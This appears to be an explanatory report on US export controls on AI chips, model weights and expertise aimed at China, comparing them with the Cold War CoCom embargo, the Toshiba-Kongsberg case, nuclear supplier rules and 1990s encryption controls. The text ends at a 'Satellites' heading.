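# Can Export-Style Controls on AI Succeed in US-China Competition?

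## What is being controlled, and what would count as success?

An export control is a legal duty to get government permission before certain goods, software or knowledge leave a country or pass to certain foreigners. The United States has had a comprehensive peacetime system of these controls since 1949. It has tightened them on China's chip industry since 2018, and since October 2022 it has also restricted the chips that Chinese companies use to train AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, issues the licenses and investigates violations. Its powers rest on a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act. Unlike the laws before it, this one has no expiry date, as Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) point out in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

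Gatekeeping is the broader term for any arrangement in which certain users need permission from a government or a company to get a technology. An AI company that refuses accounts to customers in China is therefore a gatekeeper too.

### Chips, models and people

Controls meant to keep advanced AI from a rival can target chips, finished models or the people who know how to build them. Chips matter for the computing they provide, which developers can also rent from data centers over a network (remote access). A finished model is a file of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The people who build models know which training methods work, which ones fail, and how to keep a huge cluster of chips running.

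Chips became the first target because they are the easiest of the three to control. They are physical goods that can be tracked through shipments and invoices and counted by inspectors afterwards. A chip in one data center is unavailable to any other, whereas a model can be copied without its first owner losing it. Chips also depend on a long supply chain with several chokepoints, which are steps run by so few suppliers that controlling them controls the product. The United States makes 47 percent of the world's chip manufacturing equipment, Japan 30 percent and the Netherlands 17 percent, according to 2020 figures cited in *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025). Acting together, the three governments could therefore withhold about 94 percent of the supply.

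Physical goods also have a drawback, because buyers who see a rule coming can stockpile them. For this reason, BIS made its October 2022 chip rules enforceable before the public comment period closed, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The government has also tried to control models directly. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, restricted Chinese access to the weights of the most advanced American models with private weights (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). BIS never enforced the rule. It announced the rescission in May 2025 and formalized it in a later rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Another restriction did take effect, but lasted only eighteen days. On June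 12, 2026, the government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restriction after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

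### One shipment, from order to inspection

Suppose a California company has an order for 2,000 advanced AI chips from a Malaysian-owned cloud company with a data center in Johor.

The seller first classifies the chip using the Commerce Control List, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each controlled good, software or technology a classification number, a description and a reason for control. Advanced AI chips are classified under 3A090 based on their performance. The seller then checks whether an item with that number needs a license for its destination. Malaysia is now one of the destinations for which these chips need a license. BIS added it in November 2026, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully sold item to a user or place the license rules forbid. The requirement would not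 have applied if the buyer had been a subsidiary of an American company that met certain reporting duties.

When the seller applies, BIS considers the chip, the stated end use, the reliability of each party and any government intelligence. It has nine days to ask for more information, refer the application to other departments, return it or decide it. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each review the application, with 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

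If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides the case within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes within 11 days. The case can then go to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the President. Fergusson and colleagues put the limit for the whole interagency process at 90 days, though requests for information can pause the count and the President has no deadline.

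The regulations set a presumption of denial for some combinations of item and customer and a presumption of approval for others, and officials decide the rest case by case. Approval often comes with conditions. A license requirement is therefore much weaker than a ban, and approvals can cover large quantities. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records of licenses that BIS granted for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they are evidence of American policy, not of what Chinese companies actually have.

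The last step is the end-use check. An official may investigate the Johor buyer before BIS grants the license, or visit after delivery to see whether the chips are where they should be. Such checks reach a small share of trade. In 2023 BIS processed 37,943 license applications and carried out 1,509 end-use checks of both kinds, by the count in GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), or about one check for every 25 applications. And a visit to Johor could confirm that 2,000 chips were sitting in their racks without revealing that a company in Beijing was renting all of them. The November 2026 rule is an attempt to close that hole by bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains. ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's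 official term for artificial intelligence.)

### The legal tools

While the control list covers items, the Entity List names foreign companies and people whom the government reasonably believes to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a license to supply them. BIS added 465 names in 2023. The list's obvious weakness is that it restricts only the parties it names. In November 2020 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS never listed Honor, and Honor went back to dealing with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

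An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for and what the seller knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.23 “Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment* is the main example for AI. Its February 2025 text forbids unlicensed sales of many ordinary components, some much less advanced than an AI chip, if the seller has "knowledge" that they will go into a supercomputer in China. Knowledge includes having good reason to know, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking. The November 2026 rule applies the same approach to rented computing. If the California company knows that the Johor data center will supply a significant volume of computing to a firm headquartered in China, that alone triggers a license requirement, wherever the data center is.

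The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods that have never been in the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad falls under US regulations if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The rule reaches far because so many chip factories use American tools. In 2020 BIS used it to cover any firm in the world that made chips for Huawei with US technology. Cremean objects that the rule also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to remove American tools.

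The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies export controls to people through the deemed export rule. Its *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. If a company would need a license to mail a chip design to China, it would also need one to show the design to a Chinese engineer in Texas. BIS's *Deemed exports* says the rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens, which excludes many immigrant engineers. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export applications in 2019, about 4 percent of all applications it received. About 44 percent of the deemed export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

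All these tools work through published rules, which take time to write. BIS can act fastest by letter. A paragraph of § 744.23 lets it inform a single company that a particular sale now needs a license because of an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" a forbidden end use. A senior official can also give the notice orally and follow it in writing within two working days. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China, though the company had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for excess stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) reports the official reason, that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", which follows the regulation nearly word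 for word.

### Four aims, and how to tell whether each has worked

People who disagree about whether chip controls "work" often have different goals in mind. The Congressional Research Service lists the official purposes as restricting China's access to advanced chips, slowing its development of competitive capabilities, and sustaining the American lead. These amount to denial and delay. The government has also used controls as leverage, trading them for concessions. People who worry about AI itself often want to use controls to gain time for safety research or building defenses.

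Denial means that China does not get the item, or does not get enough of it to matter. A single stolen copy of a model's weights ends denial for that model. The threshold for chips is much higher, and a few thousand smuggled processors would show that some chips get past the controls, but not that a Chinese lab can train a leading model on them. US regulations already contain a usable test of failure, called foreign availability, which is met when the target can in fact get a comparable item from a non-US source in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. Success would mean that Chinese developers' data centers stay unbuilt or half empty for lack of chips, and that no other supplier, including Huawei, makes up the shortage.

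Delay is harder to judge because it requires a comparison with a world without controls, which nobody can observe. If Chinese models trail American ones by a year, the controls may have caused the lag, or it may have existed anyway. Better evidence would be a gap that widens after a control takes effect and narrows after officials loosen it, together with Chinese developers blaming postponed projects on a shortage of chips. A gap that closes steadily under strict enforcement would count as failure. A control could also count as a success in its third year and a failure by its tenth, if Chinese companies cut off from American suppliers build a domestic industry sooner than they otherwise would have and more than make up the lost time.

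A control used for bargaining succeeds when the government gives it up for something it values more, which is nearly the reverse of the test for denial. In 2025 BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses for sales to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. That is a success of a kind, though the United States only regained a supply that China had been holding back, and Beijing could just as well conclude that its own export controls had removed an American one. The H20 chip is a worse case. In August 2025 the administration approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, after which Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and reportedly pressed for looser controls on advanced memory. A concession achieves little if the other side does not much want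 it. Signs of failure are controls lifted for nothing in return, or a counterpart that has learned to withhold its own exports as leverage.

A control meant to gain time for safety work or defense must cause delay, but it succeeds only if someone uses the lead to finish identifiable work. That could mean repairing software flaws before a rival's model can exploit them, or putting better methods for testing and controlling AI systems into use before the next generation arrives. If the leading companies use the whole lead to build stronger models faster, the control has failed at this aim, even if it has achieved its others. As a small example, the eighteen-day restriction on Anthropic's models gave the Commerce Department time for a review, and the restriction's value depends on what that review changed.

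Before controlling an emerging technology, officials must by law consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and how effectively the control would limit its spread. These factors bear on denial and delay. They don't cover bargaining or the use of the time gained, so a control could satisfy the statute without helping with either.

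### The case for controls and the case from diffusion

Supporters of controls argue that advanced AI takes so much computing, both to train a model and to run it for millions of users or for an army, that smuggling on the necessary scale is difficult. The machines that make the best chips come almost entirely from the United States and its allies. China's government set itself the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, years before the strict controls, so it would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, and American sales before 2018 helped it do so. Selling more now would make up for what Chinese factories cannot yet produce. A control can also succeed without being airtight. If it makes computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese labs during the years when AI is improving fastest, it gives the United States what Cremean's note calls "breathing room" to build factories at home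 and keep its lead. It also hinders uses that BIS names as threats, such as weapons design and cyber-espionage.

Opponents of the controls argue that diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to others, happens faster than any list of banned goods can keep up with. Chipmakers can design products that fall just below any threshold. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia sold China a modified chip, the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its language model. When direct purchases are blocked, buyers have more reason to go through subsidiaries or rent computing in a third country. Methods spread through papers and the people who know them, and anyone may download open-weight models. The controls also hurt American firms. China buys 31.4 percent of the world's semiconductors and American firms supply 53.4 percent of those purchases, by figures Cremean cites for chips of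 all kinds, and that revenue pays for research on the next generation. A New York Fed study found that the October 2022 rules cut the market value of affected American firms by $130 billion. On this view, the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market at American firms' expense, and China will eventually no longer need anything the United States could withhold.

This argument is very strong against permanent denial, which has rarely been possible for any technology. It holds against delay only if a lab that has learned the methods can get by with much less computing than the leaders, and if China can replace foreign chipmaking equipment within a few years. If either premise is false, chips still matter after the ideas have spread.

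## What did the Cold War embargo on machine tools and computers achieve?

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies embargoed exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc and China. They coordinated the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris and by the end had 17 members (all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia). Computers were among the main targets, and the embargo lasted long enough to show how the effects of export controls change over time.

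### A committee without a treaty

A declassified CIA note describes CoCom as a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing under international law. In *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, the Wall Street Journal reporters Kempe and Lachica (1984) found that it had no plaque on its door and no entry in the Paris phone book. It had a staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989). The obscurity suited its members. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, reports that West German officials thought a formal CoCom would probably collapse, because the French would not acknowledge it publicly and parliaments would have to debate the embargo.

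The members agreed on a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. They argued mostly about the industrial list, because it covered civilian goods with military potential, such as jet engines, computers and air traffic control equipment. Members embargoed the most sensitive of these goods and could make an exception for a particular sale only by unanimous consent. They allowed sales of other goods in fixed quantities, or on condition that the seller's government monitored how the buyer used them.

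The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It then shrank to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958, partly because European governments wanted to trade. *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (Mastanduno 1990) notes that American officials generally favored broader and deeper restrictions than their allies did. At first, US aid gave those officials enough leverage to get their way. In 1949 aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was larger than the aid. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* deals in large part with how the allies cooperated effectively despite their differences.

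A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to Moscow asked its own government, which took the request to a committee that met weekly in Paris. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, with a two-week extension. American reviewers missed the deadline most often. In 1977 the committee turned down only 31 of 1,087 requests. The United States had objected in 30 of those 31 cases, even though American firms, which led the world in computers, made close to half of all requests. The approval rate understates the embargo's effect, since firms had little reason to apply for sales that were sure to be refused. Still, the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions, according to the National Academies study *Balancing the National Interest* (1987).

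Enforcement was the embargo's weak point, because each government licensed and policed its own exporters and decided for itself whether to submit a sale to CoCom. Wrubel gives the example of Cyril Bath, an American company that applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because the Soviets could get such presses from France. CoCom blocked the sale anyway, because France had never asked permission for its own exports and would not admit to them. Cyril Bath lost the order, and the Soviet Union still got its presses.

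### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

A milling machine shapes metal with a rotating cutter. The more axes it can move along at once, the more complicated the curves it can cut. CoCom allowed sales of two-axis machines to the Soviet Union, but in 1979 a Soviet trading organization, Tekmashimport, sought nine-axis machines.

The Soviet navy wanted quieter submarine propellers. A spy ring led by the American John Walker had told Moscow that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their noise. Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four machines for about $17 million. Each was two stories high, weighed at least 100 tons and could cut a propeller 11 meters across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers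 that guided the cutters, for about $2 million. These details come from *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* by the Norwegian defense historian Wicken (1988).

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg disguised their exports mostly through false paperwork. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electric utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers ran two axes. According to the Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the company fitted the machines with two-axis controllers to get the export license and planned from the start for them to be converted in the Soviet Union. Customs officers in both countries lacked the means to check such equipment physically. The court found that Japanese licensing officials assumed "that truth is written in all the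 application forms". The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and 1984. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), four more machines, with five axes, followed, described as drilling machines.

Nobody enforcing the export controls caught any of this at the time. In the best-known account, a former Wako Koeki employee, Hitori Kumagai, tried to sell his silence, failed, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985, but Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from other clues. Norway then had six officials overseeing export licenses, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office. Norwegian police later established that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974. Most controlled three axes, and Wicken doubts that these helped Soviet industry much. He attributes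 the serious violations to a computer division close to bankruptcy and to engineers who saw the CoCom rules as protection for American business.

American officials described the damage as enormous. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion to catch up. Senator Jesse Helms told Congress that the distance at which NATO could hear a Soviet submarine had fallen from 200 miles to 10. King's College London found estimates of the harm to the US Navy ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which is too wide a range for any of the figures to deserve much trust.

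There are good reasons to doubt that the machines made the submarines quiet. Norwegian defense researchers held that Soviet submarine noise had been halving about every three years since the late 1960s, through many small changes to hulls, engines and propellers. One of the quieter new classes, the Oscar, appeared in 1981, two years before the first Toshiba machine arrived. Wicken also concludes that the loudest part of a nuclear submarine was its machinery, and that Soviet craftsmen could already finish a quiet propeller by hand, as American yards largely did. A law firm hired by Toshiba reported that the company's workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. An American official replied that "the submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in", according to Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. But Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty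 in Export Case* reports that US authorities later contradicted one another on whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale.

Norwegian officials settled on the most believable claim, which is that the machines let the shipyard make good propellers much faster. Hand finishing is slow, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines, so the sale probably saved the Soviet Union time across its fleet without giving it a new ability. The embargo failed to delay the Soviet Union in this case, but that was a smaller failure than Congress believed in 1987.

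The criminal penalties were tiny. Prosecutors could not charge anyone with selling the machines because the three-year time limit had passed. They instead won convictions over spare cutter heads and software that Toshiba Machine had sent in 1984. The court fined the company 2 million yen (about $15,700), less than 0.1% of the original sale. Two executives received suspended sentences of ten months and a year. The judges added that there was "no proof that this transaction has interfered with international peace and security".

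Other punishments were far heavier. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a penalty that King's College London values at more than $100 million, and the parent company's chairman and president resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. The United States banned federal purchases from both groups for three years, with exceptions, and restricted imports, under an order reproduced in the National Archives' *Executive Orders*. Japan and Norway also hired more licensing staff and tightened their laws. Wicken argues that a Pentagon office had publicized the case to save strict controls when Congress was inclined to loosen them, and if that was the office's aim, it succeeded.

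### How much of the Soviet lag did the embargo cause?

The propeller machines were part of a much larger Soviet campaign to acquire Western technology. Declassified US reports that Wrubel draws on describe two programs. The Military Industrial Commission, a government body for the arms industry, collected blueprints and single pieces of Western hardware that could improve Soviet weapons. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services diverted manufacturing and test equipment to arms factories. A 1985 report estimated that as many as 5,000 Soviet military research projects were benefiting from Western technology in the 1980s. The agencies that produced such figures favored tighter controls, and the number of projects is a poor guide to how much any of them gained.

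The most conspicuous Soviet copies were computers. The Riad mainframes reproduced IBM's 360 and 370 series, and the Agat personal computer reproduced the Apple II. Copying saved research, but it could only begin after the original came out. IBM announced the 360 in 1964, and the first Riad machines appeared in the early 1970s, a lag of seven or eight years for a design that Soviet engineers could study in detail. The lag was much smaller in some other fields. According to the 1985 report, Soviet weapons were equal to American ones, or slightly ahead, in the materials, explosives and sensors used in tanks, artillery and several kinds of missile.

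Central planning probably caused most of the Soviet lag in computers. Soviet engineers needed years to build IBM's architecture in quantity even after they had the design, so lack of access to it did not cause the delay. Thane Gustafson, in a study Wrubel cites, concluded that the Soviet system could not benefit from importing finished high-technology products. A factory manager whose bonus depended on this month's output had good reason to avoid a new process that might interrupt it. Industries outside the embargo had the same problem. The Soviet Union legally bought a car factory from Fiat in 1966 and was still building cars derived from the same Fiat model twenty years later.

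The embargo had its clearest effect on the most powerful computers. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of computer controls, call the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War. Their main evidence is the small number of known cases in which a hostile country covertly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. The finding is plausible, although the Commerce Department paid for the study and successful smuggling is hard to detect. Very few firms made supercomputers, they sold few of them, and a machine of that size needed the maker's engineers to keep it running. The effort Moscow put into buying forbidden equipment also suggests that the controls made it scarce.

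The embargo most likely lengthened a lag that Soviet institutions had created, mainly in the most advanced machine tools and computers. Nobody can reliably estimate how many years of the lag each cause accounts for. China's chip and AI companies compete with one another and sell abroad, so weaknesses in its own economy would add much less to the effect of equally strong controls than they did in the Soviet case.

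The embargo also cost US exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to the National Academies study. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* quotes this figure and objects that the burden fell hardest on the newest products, where American firms had their greatest advantage.

### The threshold that would not stay put

By the late 1980s manufacturers around the world were making personal computers by the million, and officials could no longer treat every computer as a strategic good. To separate supercomputers from other machines, they set a threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of a machine's maximum theoretical calculating speed. Sales of computers above the threshold could require a license and special safeguards.

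Computers repeatedly outgrew the performance thresholds used to control their export. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete, when the US definition stood at 195 MTOPS. In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the threshold to 2,000, but after talks with Japan, the other main producer, it put 1,500 into force early in 1994. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers, with almost no limits for close allies and a near-total ban for states such as Iran and North Korea. China and Russia were in the third tier, where the threshold depended on the buyer.

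Goodman and colleagues had meanwhile worked out how to tell whether any threshold makes sense. They argue that a control on computers depends on three premises. Some military problems must need that much computing. Some hostile country must have the scientists and military programs to use it. And the machines must have features that make control practical. If the last premise is false, the policy cannot work, however serious the threat.

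They derive two bounds from this. The lower bound is the level of performance beneath which computers are too common to control. It depends on how many units makers sell, how small the machines are, how many suppliers and dealers handle them, and how easily a buyer can expand a modest machine into a powerful one. The upper bound is the computing power needed for the least demanding military use that requires more than the lower bound. A useful threshold has to fall between the two, because a lower one would have the government trying to control machines that anyone can buy, and a higher one would leave that military use uncontrolled.

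Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995. They found two clusters of uses above it: weapons research, starting at about 7,000, and military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000. A threshold of 6,000 would therefore have worked that year. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. If so, controls would stop working for the weapons research cluster within about two years and for the military operations cluster within about five.

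The table sets the US thresholds for China and Russia beside these estimates.

| Date | License threshold for China and Russia (MTOPS) | Level too common to control, per Goodman and colleagues (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | no estimate |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers | 4,000–5,000 in mid-1995, about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers | above 16,000 before the end of the decade |
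| January 2002 | 190,000 for all buyers | no estimate |

The civilian threshold of 1996 fell inside the useful range. This was probably deliberate, since Georgia Tech credits *Building on the Basics* with providing much of the basis for the changes that President Clinton announced in October 1995. The military threshold, at 2,000 MTOPS, was less than half the level the same study considered controllable, and it stayed there for more than three years. A weapons laboratory could get an equivalent machine through any number of dealers, though refusing to sell to it directly may still be right in principle. Congress made the thresholds harder to change in 1997, when it wrote notification and inspection duties for these sales into law. Goodman and colleagues had asked for a review at least every twelve months, and observed that officials tended to put reviews off until industry pressure forced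 one.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) by 2004. In 1996, exporting many of those desktops to a civilian buyer in China would have required a license.

Besides getting faster chips, buyers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that shared a single calculation, and a rule that measures one machine at a time is poorly suited to clusters. Goodman and colleagues gave clusters little attention in their 1995 estimates but warned that they would become a growing problem. They also suspected that most military uses of high-performance computing would be possible on uncontrollable machines by the end of the decade. Under the framework, a threshold can still work if the feared uses keep needing more computing as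 ordinary machines improve, because the useful range then moves upward and stays open. The range closes when those needs stay fixed, as they mostly do for the design of a given weapon.

### What replaced CoCom

The members dissolved CoCom on March 31, 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. On July 12, 1996, they set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had more members and aimed to prevent the spread of weapons, as Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)* notes. Russia, a former target of the embargo, was among the founders, but China has never joined.

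Wassenaar members still agree on common control lists and tell each other about some of the licenses they refuse, but they no longer have a veto. CoCom let any member stop another's sale, at least when the exporting government reported it and honored the result. Each government now decides its own licenses, and a member that has refused a sale can do no more than complain when another member makes it. Changes to the lists still require consensus, so Russia can block the addition of a technology that every former CoCom member wants to control.

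## Why have nuclear controls lasted when those on encryption and satellites were loosened?

Countries that sell nuclear technology have kept strict common rules on it for about fifty years. Over the same period, the United States dropped most of its limits on encryption software and moved commercial satellites off its munitions list. The nuclear rules cover a material that is hard to make and can be measured, and nearly every government that could sell it wants the rules to work. Neither was true of encryption. Satellites were scarce and easy to spot, but other countries were willing to sell them.

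### Nuclear material

The nuclear rules grew out of the failure of earlier controls to stop India from exploding a nuclear device in May 1974. Documents published by the Wilson Center show that a reactor sold by Canada had helped make the plutonium. Exporters already had a list of goods that they would sell only under international inspection, but the list left out technology, and France had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which the list was based. After the test, France and several other exporters founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to apply their restrictions to all states, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. The group now has 48 member governments, including Russia and China.

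The Nuclear Suppliers Group's main list is called the trigger list because selling anything on it triggers conditions, which are described in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from the Vienna research center VCDNP. A buyer without nuclear weapons must accept full-scope safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all its nuclear material, not just the imported part. The buyer must also guard the material and may re-export only on the same terms. Equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium carries further conditions. A second list covers dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers. Membership is voluntary and each government issues its own licenses, but a member that refuses a sale tells the others so they can refuse it too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy.

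Inspectors can check on buyers because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both can be weighed. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. For each plant, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be close to zero. Accounting works well at a reactor, where the fuel comes in rods that inspectors can count. But a large reprocessing plant may handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year in liquid form, and a measurement error of 1 percent there is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

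The system has had serious failures. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor. Pakistan used them for its own bomb, and Khan's network later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, partly through firms in countries that belonged to the suppliers group. Governments broke up the network only after stopping a ship bound for Libya in 2003. Even so, the buyers needed years of further work. Iran got its first designs in 1987 and announced its first enriched uranium in 2006, and Libya gave up its program while many of its centrifuges were still in crates.

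North Korea relied much less on foreign suppliers. It built a reactor based on a 1950s British design and fueled it with uranium from its own mines. In 1992 IAEA inspectors compared samples from the site with the government's declaration and found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Detecting this did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, though in 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Export controls deserve only part of the credit. American security guarantees gave countries like West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also makes political exceptions. In 2008 its members agreed to sell trigger-list items to India for inspected civilian plants (*India NSG Exemption*, 2008), although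 India has nuclear weapons and does not accept full-scope safeguards.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War the United States classed all encryption as a munition. Few companies made encryption equipment, and they sold it mostly to governments. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) judge that export controls prevented the wide use of encryption for forty of the fifty years they were in force. Both opposed the policy, which makes the concession more believable. The encryption controls therefore lasted about as long as the Nuclear Suppliers Group has existed.

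In the 1990s the argument over encryption controls was mainly about key length. Under a 1992 deal with the software company RSA Data Security, the government quickly approved products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion. A personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Breaking a 56-bit key, the length in the government's own standard, took 2^16, or about 65,000, times as long. Whenever computers double in speed, a key of fixed length loses the equivalent of one bit of strength, and by the end of the decade customers around the world expected 128 bits.

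Officials had reason to resist even weak encryption, because an interception system has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record and can't pick out the interesting ones if everyone encrypts. The export controls also kept encryption weak inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to pay for two versions, so it sold the exportable one at home too.

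Foreign companies sold the strong encryption that U.S. controls kept American firms from exporting. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22 percent more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms. One German company, Brokat, had won half the European internet banking market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. An industry group that opposed the controls helped pay for the survey, and an earlier government study had found that some foreign products were weaker than advertised. But buyers usually couldn't tell the difference, so American firms still lost those sales.

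The courts also put pressure on encryption controls. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department said he did, and at first said he also needed one for the academic paper describing the method. Bernstein sued. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that source code, the text of a program as people write and read it, is speech, and that the license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on it. Two of the three judges objected to the licensing rules because officials had unlimited discretion, applicants could not go to court, and the 90-day limit on decisions no longer applied once a case reached the President.

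The *Bernstein* ruling never became a lasting precedent. The full court withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. A judge ended the suit in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing (Brausch 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). The 1999 judges had declined to say whether object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, counts as speech. Model weights are closer to object code because nobody can read them as text, so the case would be of limited help to a company challenging controls on weights.

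The US government loosened its encryption controls in steps. In September 1998 it eased exports of products with 56-bit keys. That December it persuaded the Wassenaar members to exempt mass-market products only up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything stronger. In January 2000 new US rules made key length largely irrelevant for most products, and in June the European Union ended its controls on sales among its members and to close partners. The United States matched this in July, and Wassenaar dropped the 64-bit limit in December, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*. The United States kept controls on sales to the customers that American intelligence cared about most. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* describes continuing review of strong encryption sold to foreign governments and militaries.

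Diffie and Landau attribute the collapse of encryption controls mainly to the internet, which created huge civilian demand for encryption, and to open-source software, which had no single manufacturer to regulate. Political pressure determined the timing. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees, and Vice President Gore, who announced the change, needed Silicon Valley's support in the coming presidential election.

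### Satellites

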